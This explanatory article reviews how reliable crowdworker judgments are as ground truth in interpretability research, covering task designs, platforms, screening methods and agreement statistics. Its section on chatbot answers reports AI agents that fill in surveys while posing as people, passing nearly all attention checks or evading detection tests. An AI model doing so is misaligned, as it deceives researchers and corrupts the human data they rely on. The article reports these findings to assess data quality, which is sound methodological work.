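# How reliable are crowdworker judgments as ground truth for interpretability research?

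## What do interpretability researchers ask crowdworkers to judge?

Interpretability research tries to explain what the components of a neural network respond to and why a model gives the outputs it does. To check a proposed explanation, many researchers use the answers of crowdworkers, who do small tasks for small payments through an online platform. The researchers treat those answers as ground truth, meaning the answers they count as correct when they score a method.

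Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers containing keywords for explainability or interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7%) reported a human study of any kind. A keyword search also picks up papers that never claimed to explain anything to people, so the percentage may understate how often researchers test such claims. Even so, human studies are rare enough that the field relies heavily on the few it has.

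### Units, features and explanations

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of many units, or neurons. For each input, a unit produces a number called its activation, which is high when the unit responds strongly. In image networks, researchers usually treat each output channel of a layer as one unit, as *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes. To find out what a unit responds to, they run a large set of images through the network and pick out the top-activating inputs, the images that produce the highest activations. A neuron explanation is a short description of what makes the unit respond, such as "lizard". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places.

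Many units, however, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activations from a dense list of numbers into a list in which nearly every entry is zero. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this process for image models. Each entry is a feature, or latent, and researchers hope that each one stands for a single thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature in a language model that is most active on the English translation of "living room" and does not respond to French. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the feature descriptions in that paper, and some of them were wrong.

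### Five kinds of task

To test an explanation of a neuron, or unit, researchers usually show crowdworkers a description and the images that activate the unit most, then ask whether the two match. Bau and colleagues did this for Network Dissection, their automatic method of labelling units. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them 15 images per unit with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They then asked the raters a yes-or-no question, whether a given phrase described most of the patches.

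*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a later labelling method, asked three raters per neuron how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that a description fit a set of ten images. The method's descriptions averaged 3.57, less than one point above the 2.61 average for descriptions drawn at random from the same vocabulary. The paper treats the random descriptions' score, which is well above the bottom of the scale, as a sign of noise in the crowd. Generous raters would produce the same score, since a vague word fits ten varied pictures a little, and an average cannot distinguish generosity from carelessness.

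A description can pass this test and still describe the neuron poorly. Suppose a neuron responds only to lizards and the proposed description is "animal". Raters would approve it because every top-activating image shows an animal, even though the neuron doesn't respond to dogs or birds. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that the test measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description, and that it ignores weaker activations.

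Their remedy was to ask about the picture alone. In the final version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), each rater sees an explanation and 15 images and selects the images in which the concept is present. The images come from the whole range of activations, and nothing in the question mentions a neuron. Each answer is a concept label, a yes or no for one image. The researchers then combine the labels with the unit's activations, which they get by running the network, into a correlation score:

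$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is the concept label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The activations and labels have means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. A score of 1 would mean that the activation rises and falls exactly with the concept. The best explanation methods in the study scored about 0.2. This is less encouraging than the mildly positive ratings CLIP-Dissect's descriptions received on top-activating images, though the two scales can't be converted into each other.

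Labeling all 50,000 images in a dataset would cost about $600 for a single pair of neuron and explanation, so Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 180 images for each of 1,000 pairs. They collected three ratings per image because they estimated that about 23% of individual ratings on MTurk are wrong. The total cost was $2,160, or six cents for each screen of 15 images.

Other tasks have a right answer. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced word intrusion to test topic models, statistical models that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. A worker sees six words in random order: the five most probable words of one topic, and an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick out "apple" at once. When the topic's own words have nothing in common, workers can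 only guess. Eight workers judged each set, and the topic's score was the fraction of them who found the intruder. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the task to sparse autoencoders by prompting a language model to find the one text that does not activate a feature among four that do.

Zimmermann and colleagues asked MTurk workers to predict which images activate a unit in a vision model. A worker sees nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and the task uses no written descriptions. Thirty people judged each unit, and the study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. With natural photographs as the reference images, every model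 scored around 80% on the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. Scores fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme pairs.

With text, researchers often ask workers to highlight the words that justify a label. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave 6,325 MTurk workers pairs of sentences labeled with the correct relation between them. Workers highlighted the words essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. In one pair labeled "contradiction", the first sentence has an adult in black holding a stick and the second has an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

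The form required workers to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair. For a neutral pair, where the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second, they could highlight words only in the second. This restriction usefully kept workers from confusing the two sentences, but it also means that the reference answer for a neutral pair can't include words from the first sentence, even if the worker thought one mattered.

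*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines e-SNLI and six other datasets of highlighted evidence into one benchmark. It compares the words people highlighted with the words an explanation method identifies as responsible for a model's output. One measure counts a match when a human highlight and an extracted passage share more than half of the words they cover together. If a person marked three words and the method picked two of those plus one other, they share two of four words, which is exactly half, so the method gets no credit. Not all the annotators were crowdworkers. Doctors marked the exhaustive evidence for the articles on clinical trials, and the benchmark's own team annotated samples of three other datasets to measure agreement.

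In the remaining kind of task, workers judge the quality of a written explanation. In *WT5?!* (2020), five MTurk raters per example judged whether a model's explanation supported its prediction. The researchers hid an attention check, a question with a known answer, in every batch of ten and had the batch rated again if the worker failed it. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare explanations head to head. The workers often preferred explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to those that other crowdworkers had written for existing datasets.

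Rating forms have since become more detailed, but not always clearer. The form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has separate seven-point scales for coverage, redundancy, contradiction and overall quality. It describes scores from 1 to 3 as very bad and scores from 3 to 5 as acceptable but not good enough, so a 3 falls under both.

### Three things "ground truth" can mean

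Bau and colleagues use "ground truth" for two different things in one paper. One is the set of pixel labels for each concept in their image collection, which record what is in a picture. The other is the "ground-truth interpretations" of units, which are descriptions that human annotators wrote for an earlier study and record how those people interpreted each unit. Much of the trouble with crowd judgments comes from confusing such meanings, and there are three to distinguish.

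Ground truth can be a fact about the input, such as whether a photograph contains a lizard. This fact does not depend on who is looking, so crowdworkers can report it with some error, and researchers can measure that error where better labels exist. Oikarinen and colleagues did this by comparing their raters' answers with the class labels of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. In the marking task, raters judge only facts of this kind.

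The ground truth can also be a fact about what people understand. Chang and colleagues point out that no gold-standard list of topics exists for a collection of documents, so there is no correct answer about a topic's coherence for workers to get wrong. One of their puzzles used a topic made up mostly of political words. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put "taxis" in the topic. Their answer was wrong according to the key, which only records what the model did, but it shows that the topic did not seem coherent to these readers. In tasks like this, the workers' responses are themselves the ground truth. They can still mislead, since a worker who clicks at random reveals nothing about understanding, and eight people on MTurk may not resemble the people who will use the explanation. Ratings of written explanations are mostly judgments of this kind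 too, and Wiegreffe and colleagues call judgments of whether an explanation is acceptable intrinsically subjective.

The third meaning is a fact about what the model computes, which crowdworkers cannot observe. The e-SNLI workers explained why a label was correct, and no model was involved. A model might reach the same label through some quirk of wording that no worker would think to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues accept that agreement with human highlights cannot establish "whether the model actually relied on these particular rationales", and they score such agreement (plausibility) separately from the model's actual reliance on the words (faithfulness). *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains that faithfulness depends on signals inside the model that human annotators cannot access. Researchers sometimes ask raters to judge faithfulness anyway. On the coverage scale in *Enhancing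 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, raters judge whether an explanation misses any important point that contributes to the predicted label, but a rater who has only the text can judge only which points ought to contribute.

Crowd answers can still help show something about a model if the researcher measures the model separately. The correlation score, for example, takes activations from the network and uses the crowd only for labels, so raters don't have to judge what a neuron does.

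### Reliability and validity

Network Dissection includes a small test of reliability, meaning whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. One group of raters decided which human-written descriptions of units to accept, and a second group judged the accepted ones again. The second group approved 91% of them in the network's last convolutional layer and 76% in the second layer. Some drop is expected because a first vote accepts a few descriptions by chance, but a single round of voting would not have revealed it.

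A perfectly repeatable score can still lack validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from the two-image prediction task, in which the images that activate a unit least make it easy to see that the unit is not a corn detector. A worker can then rule out one of the two candidates by grouping similar-looking pictures, and choose correctly without being able to say what the unit does respond to. If thirty workers all did this, the unit could earn a high, stable interpretability score. The paper proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating reference images with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, accuracy would then fall to 50%, so anything above that comes from another source. Extra raters improve reliability because careless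 answers tend to average out, but they do not fix a task that people can solve without understanding the feature.

### How MTurk and Prolific work

On MTurk, clients called requesters posted small jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks, and workers chose which ones to do. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, and workers earned money only for approved work. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) explains that researchers choose whom to admit using a worker's approval rate, the percentage of submitted tasks that requesters approved. CLIP-Dissect admitted only raters in the United States with an approval rate above 98% and at least 10,000 approved tasks. Amazon also gave a "Masters" qualification to the workers its statistical models ranked highest.

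The approval rate is a rough guide to quality. Work that a requester never looked at counted as approved after 30 days, so a high rate may mean only that nobody objected. The rate could also fall for reasons that had nothing to do with the worker. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform and later helped to organise its workers, lists mass rejections of finished work among the workers' grievances.

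These studies paid crowdworkers a small amount for each task. Chang and colleagues paid 7 to 15 cents for a job of ten puzzles, and CLIP-Dissect paid its raters five cents per task. At five cents, a rater who spends 15 seconds on each task earns $12 an hour, which falls to $6 if they take a careful 30 seconds.

Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, offers similar filters, and researchers set them differently. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations from models that answer questions about images, required a university degree, an approval rate of at least 98% and between 1,000 and 10,000 earlier submissions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, accepted people with an approval rate of at least 95% and as few as 30 submissions. Its participants earned $8 an hour in one experiment and $13.47 an hour in another.

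Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and closed permanently on 30 September, according to its *FAQs* (2026). The closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's service for labelling data. Kauffman writes that the platform opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up.

Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect, *Reading Tea Leaves*, e-SNLI, WT5 and the neuron studies by Zimmermann's and Oikarinen's groups all relied on MTurk, and nobody can now repeat them with the same pool of workers. A rerun on Prolific would change the people, the filters and the pay together, so if the result differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original judgments were unreliable or the workers were different. Researchers can still reanalyse the old answers where someone published them, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with their 130,000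 responses.

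## How often are crowd answers careless, wrong or produced by AI?

A crowdworker who labels a photograph of a newt as a lizard may have misclicked, misunderstood the instructions or not known the difference. The worker may also have clicked without looking, lied to get the job or asked a chatbot. The wrong label looks the same whatever the cause, but only some of these errors cancel out when several people judge the same picture.

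### Which errors average out

A majority vote removes most occasional mistakes if raters make them independently. For example, if three raters each mislabel one picture in ten, two or more of them will mislabel the same picture only 2.8% of the time.

Errors from misread instructions are harder to correct by majority vote. If the instructions don't specify whether a toy lizard counts as a lizard, most raters may choose the same reading, and if the researcher meant the other one, a tenth rater will probably repeat the mistake of the first nine. Missing knowledge has a similar effect, because people who can't tell newts from lizards mislabel the same pictures. Occasionally the mistake is the researcher's. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that the reference answers used to test workers are not always clear, correct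 or complete.

Workers who click at random pull scores towards chance. In the two-image prediction task of Zimmermann and colleagues, a worker who guesses is right half the time. If one worker in ten guessed, a unit on which careful workers score 83% would average about 80%. Recruiting more people from the same pool would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the guessers are spread evenly across methods, they shrink the differences between methods but do not change their order.

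Lazy answers are often not random, though. Some workers agree with everything or pick the first option. In the marking task of Oikarinen and colleagues, a worker who marks nothing is right about every image that lacks the concept. If the concept appears in two of the 15 images, and the form lets workers submit without marking any, that worker is right about 87% of the images.

Fraud includes inventing a profile to qualify for a study, running several accounts and running automated scripts. Fraudulent answers differ systematically from honest ones. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* compares suspected bots with probable humans on 59 questions and reports significantly different answers on 50 of them. The suspected bots also left fewer questions blank (5% against 13%), so a complete form does not prove that the respondent was careful.

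Workers who consult the same chatbot tend to get similar answers, so a mistake by the chatbot can appear in several votes that the researcher assumes are independent.

### What attention checks catch

The simplest attention check is an instruction to give a particular answer. *The Dark Tetrad Traits Differentially Predict Gossip Frequency and Motives*, a psychology study on MTurk, included five such items, including one that told people to choose option four, and the researchers flagged anyone who failed three or more. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, participants had to type the word "fiSH" with the same capitals, and the researchers removed 69 of 509 people for a wrong or blank answer. These checks catch people who are not reading, but workers who have learned to recognise them can pass every one and rush through the rest of the task. Kutlu and colleagues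 note that such questions are easy to tell apart from the real task.

A gold item, which is an ordinary task item with a known answer, is harder to spot. For concept labels, it could be a photograph that certainly contains the concept, since a worker who marks nothing would pass on a photograph without it. Gold items also catch people who misunderstood the task or lack the knowledge for it. But they need a right answer, and there is none when workers judge how convincing an explanation is. A researcher who writes gold items for such a task will remove people who disagree with the researcher.

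Researchers can also check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. Prolific describes paired questions where anyone who answers "true" to one should answer "false" to the other. These catch people who click at random or agree with everything, but not people who read the questions and lie.

Kutlu and colleagues asked MTurk workers whether web pages were relevant to a search, and required some of them to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support each answer. Across more than 10,000 judgments, the workers who had to supply an excerpt gave more accurate ratings, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per judgment with an excerpt and 27 without. Image raters could similarly be asked to circle the object in question, such as a lizard, which would make it harder to answer without looking.

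Every check also removes some people who were doing the job properly. If those people differ from the rest, the remaining sample may be less representative than the original.

### Pew's test of three screening methods

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a study from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, measured how excluding respondents changes a sample. It compared three methods of screening out "bogus respondents", who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish and collect the reward. Mercer applied all three to the same 11,114 US adults, who took an online survey in November 2024. Earlier studies at Pew and elsewhere had found that checking for people who finish too quickly, or who always choose the same option, misses most bogus respondents.

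Trap questions were about things almost certainly untrue of anyone in the sample. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one of four traps. Automated prescreening used Sentry, a commercial system that includes a few questions before the survey and checks of the respondent's device and location. Nearly half the sample failed at least one of its checks, most often because of a poor written answer. Voter file matching kept only people whose details matched a record in a national database of registered voters, which removed 64% of the sample.

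Nobody was turned away during the survey, so Mercer could recalculate the results without the people each method would have removed:

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | almost unchanged |
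| Average gain for an option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Many of the yes-or-no questions were about uncommon characteristics, so hardly anyone answering honestly would say yes to ten. Attentive people should also give the same answer whichever option comes first. By both measures, trap questions and prescreening improved the sample, but voter file matching made it worse.

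Voter file matching failed because it removed many careful respondents and kept some bogus ones. About half the respondents declined to give their name and address, and they answered more carefully than the rest. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a voter record, though possibly not their own.

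For the election figures, even the screening methods that worked moved the estimate away from the actual result. Trump won by about two points, but the unscreened sample showed a tie, and every method shifted the estimate towards Harris. Mercer's explanation is that the genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, while many bogus respondents claimed to have voted for the winner. These two errors had partly offset each other, and screening removed only the second.

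Pew could not directly check how many of the excluded people were bogus respondents. Prescreening removed nearly three times as many people as the trap questions for a broadly similar improvement, so it probably discarded many honest answers.

Researchers also often filter labels by dropping the workers who agree least with the others. Tardy, Roze and Poupet (2023) tested this in *LC-Score* with 26 MTurk workers, who ranked 48 French news articles, three at a time, by how easy they were to understand. To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the judgments into two halves, scored the articles from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. This split-half reliability averaged 0.65 over 1,000 random splits, and dropping low-agreement workers did not raise it.

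Tardy and colleagues suggest that disagreement is useful in a task like this. If two articles are about equally difficult, honest readers will disagree over how to rank them, and that disagreement shows that the articles are close. It is also possible that the filter removed some good workers along with the bad, because each worker's agreement rate was a rough figure. The workers made 576 rankings, or about 22 each, and only two other people ranked each set of three articles. One small study of rankings can't show whether the filter works for yes-or-no labels, but it is a reason to test the filter before relying on it.

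### Differences between platforms

Pew's respondents came from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, so its 18% should not be applied to workers from other sources. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms that manage their own panels gave better data than hybrid networks on nearly all measures, and hybrid networks gave better data than marketplaces that combine many suppliers. Platforms with their own panels charged more but cost the least per response of adequate quality.

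Prolific, which runs a direct panel, paid for the study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors work at Prolific and a third used to advise the company. The study also used Prolific's own detector of AI agents, which are programs that can fill in a survey on their own, and outside researchers cannot examine that detector.

A second comparison, with no Prolific employees among its authors, ranks the platforms in a similar order. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests for AI on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, while other tests caught very few AI agents. Five tests separated people from agents, and the researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the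 five as a possible AI.

By that rule, 2.4% of the people tested in person failed. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 14.3% on Clickworker, 19.6% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% among MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch. Most samples had only about 100 or 200 people, so the middle of this ranking is uncertain. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the in-person rate.

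Gordon and colleagues detected agents in only 11–16% of MTurk responses, and in at most 1% on every other platform. On MTurk, 37% of respondents failed a single test by Zhang and colleagues, which looks for unnatural typing and pasting. Differences between the tests probably account for much of the gap, since a person who copies an answer from elsewhere can fail Zhang's test without using an agent. The responses that Gordon's team flagged looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

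Both comparisons are recent, so they are weak evidence about older interpretability data. *Reading Tea Leaves*, Network Dissection and e-SNLI collected their judgments years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so any errors in those judgments came from people or simple scripts.

For new studies, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages: a baseline study open to many people, then a main study open only to those who gave good answers in the baseline. This moves the screening out of the main study, but the people who pass may still differ from those who fail, so the risk that Pew ran into remains.

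### Answers from a chatbot

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early, high estimate of AI use by crowdworkers. The researchers paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT was released and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It classified between 33% and 46% of them as AI-written, depending on the classification threshold. The sample was very small, and the researchers had picked the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model.

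*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated AI use at about a third among 168 workers. The researchers then assigned 720 other workers to nine versions of the task. With no restrictions, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%, but only 15.8% of workers admitted it. Counting only strict signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast answer or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, gave 10.9%. The classifier's estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent them from copying the text.

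The follow-up also supports the worry about shared errors. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI were much more similar to one another than the human ones were (45.6% against 27.1% on a similarity measure), but they kept more of the keywords that carried essential information.

Researchers first worried about workers using AI for help, then about AI replacing workers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

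That result makes ordinary attention checks close to useless against a well-designed agent, but it does not show that such agents are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying undetected on a platform, where an agent would need a verified identity and a believable history across many studies. Two of these authors also have ties to Prolific, but the tests by Zhang and colleagues support part of the argument. One expert, who knew exactly which tests the survey contained, built an agent that those tests never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes, against about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

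#### What donated ChatGPT histories show

None of this work directly observed workers using AI in their everyday jobs. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) did, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. In an earlier study, Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The researchers later asked these workers for their Prolific records too, and 408 supplied usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

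The researchers matched the two sets of records by time. Whenever a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a study, the researchers used a language model to classify the exchange by whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer. On a sample of 100 of these submissions, the model's classifications agreed with a human coder's 88% of the time.

AI assistance appeared in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, and the rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. The 21 workers who used it most, the top 5%, produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate would have been 0.40%. Most workers who got help seem to have used it for particular questions, since 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT.

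AI assistance extended beyond writing. About 53% of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. (A submission could fall into more than one category.) Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions they reviewed, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. They also paid for all 60 reviewed submissions in which the chat showed that the study prohibited AI.

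Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some lists included the statement about AI, so the difference in the average count gave an estimate of AI use without revealing any individual's answer. That estimate was 14%, which was not significantly different from the direct result.

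#### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 1% and 46% comes from what the researchers counted. The high early figures are for one kind of task that suits a chatbot unusually well, while the 1% covers everything the workers did on Prolific. The donated histories alone give 1% if you count submissions, but 68% if you count workers who used ChatGPT on at least one study. The average donor made more than 1,700 submissions, so the 68% includes anyone who used it even once in several years.

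Estimates of AI use also depend on how it is detected. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may only have been moving their own text around. Westwood's 99.8% measures how well an AI agent performs once somebody has decided to use one, so it is not an estimate of AI use.

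The 1% figure may be somewhat low, because more than three quarters of the donors used another AI service at least monthly and Sehgal and colleagues could not see those conversations. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably get more help from AI than the average worker. The language model that read the chats cannot have missed many cases, since only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. Even if including other chatbots tripled the rate, it would be about 3%, far below the early estimates. The donated histories are the best evidence available for ordinary work on Prolific, but they do not rule out a much higher rate in tasks that are tedious for people and easy for a model.

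### Clicks and ratings

Most crowd tasks in interpretability need only clicks, ratings or highlighting. Researchers used to add an open question to such tasks to catch bots, which could click easily but could not write a sensible justification, according to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*. Chatbots can now write one, so the open question no longer offers much protection.

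Many newer defences also depend on text. Prolific's detector of AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions, so it would have missed the bounded responses in half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. The best test by Zhang and colleagues analyses typing, so it cannot assess a worker who only clicks. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that a separate system has monitored every question for non-human behaviour since February 2026. That should help against AI agents, but it is unlikely to catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer in another window and then clicks the matching option, because the mouse movements are human.

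Approval rates, the usual filter for choosing workers, do not screen out chatbot users either. A worker can rely on a chatbot for years and keep a near-perfect record if researchers approve assisted and unassisted work equally often.

Chatbot use at the rate in the donated histories would have little effect on a majority vote. If 1% of answers came from a chatbot, independently of one another, about 3 images in 10,000 would have two or more chatbot answers among their three labels. At 30%, the rate in the early summary tasks, 22% of images would. But chatbot use is concentrated in a few people, and a labelling job that lets one worker complete hundreds of screens could happen to attract one of them. Researchers can limit that risk by capping the number of screens per worker, and can check whether the result changes when they leave out the busiest workers.

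The harm done when a worker gets an answer from a chatbot also depends on what the answer is meant to record. For a concept label, such as whether a photograph contains a lizard, a chatbot may do better than a worker in a hurry, which would improve the data. The two-image prediction task is supposed to measure what people can predict about a unit, so a chatbot's answer is useless there even when it is correct. When the crowd is rating an explanation written by a language model, a worker who passes the task to a similar model gives the researcher one model's rating of another's explanation, recorded as a human judgment.

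## What does agreement between raters show, and what does it hide?

Most crowd studies have no answer key, so researchers can't count wrong answers and instead ask several people the same question and measure how often their answers match. Two different answers to a factual question can't both be right, so low agreement is a warning. High agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because people can make the same mistake. The common agreement statistics also depend on which items the researcher chose, and they can be low even when the raters are accurate.

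### How to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but some agreement happens by chance. Two workers who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and if both instead answer "no" to everything, they will agree on every item without looking at any.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

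$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement the two raters would reach if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. If both say yes to half the items, $P_e$ is 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.75 gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is designed for two raters who each sort every item into categories. For rating scales, a weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, so a 4 and a 5 count as closer than a 1 and a 5.

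In crowd studies, the same two people seldom label everything. Fleiss's kappa allows different raters for each item, as long as every item gets the same number of ratings, $n$. The agreement on item $i$ is the share of pairs of raters who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of raters who put item $i$ in category $j$. With three raters and a yes-or-no question, a unanimous item scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs matches. $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. $P_e$ is the sum of the squared shares of each answer in the whole dataset, and the rest of the calculation follows Cohen's formula.

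Krippendorff's alpha also works when some items have more ratings than others:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example as 0 or 1 for categories and as the squared difference for numbers. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends alpha for almost all labelling tasks because it is flexible. For yes-or-no labels with no missing ratings, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa.

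The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The raters' term covers people who score everything higher or lower than others do, and the error term covers the remaining variation. This version, ICC(2,1), describes a single rating by someone from a larger pool of raters, while ICC(2,k) describes the average of $k$ ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six versions, so readers can't tell from "ICC" alone which one was used. An ordinary correlation can't replace the ICC because it can be perfect even when two raters never agree, as when one scores three explanations 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 3, 4 and 5.

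Different statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool for asking questions about a network's components, reports several statistics for ratings by nine evaluators. The ratings matched exactly 32.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. But alpha was 0.021, Fleiss's kappa was −0.022, ICC(2,1) was 0.066 and ICC(2,k) was 0.377. Someone who read only the 78.4% would think the evaluators largely agreed, but their agreement was hardly better than chance.

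A single coefficient can hide even more when raters write text instead of choosing an option. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) presents two datasets with the same alpha, 0.33. Another measure, meant to capture how much better than chance the data are as a whole, gives 0.26 for one and 0.98 for the other.

### The effect of prevalence

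Suppose two raters look for a concept in photographs, and each is wrong 23% of the time, the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues estimated for MTurk. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6% of the time. That figure doesn't depend on the concept's prevalence, the share of images that contain it, but kappa does:

| | Concept in 50% of images | Concept in 10% | Concept in 1% |
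|---|---|---|---|
| Images to which each rater says yes | 50% | 28.4% | 23.5% |
| Observed agreement | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 77% | 27% | 3% |

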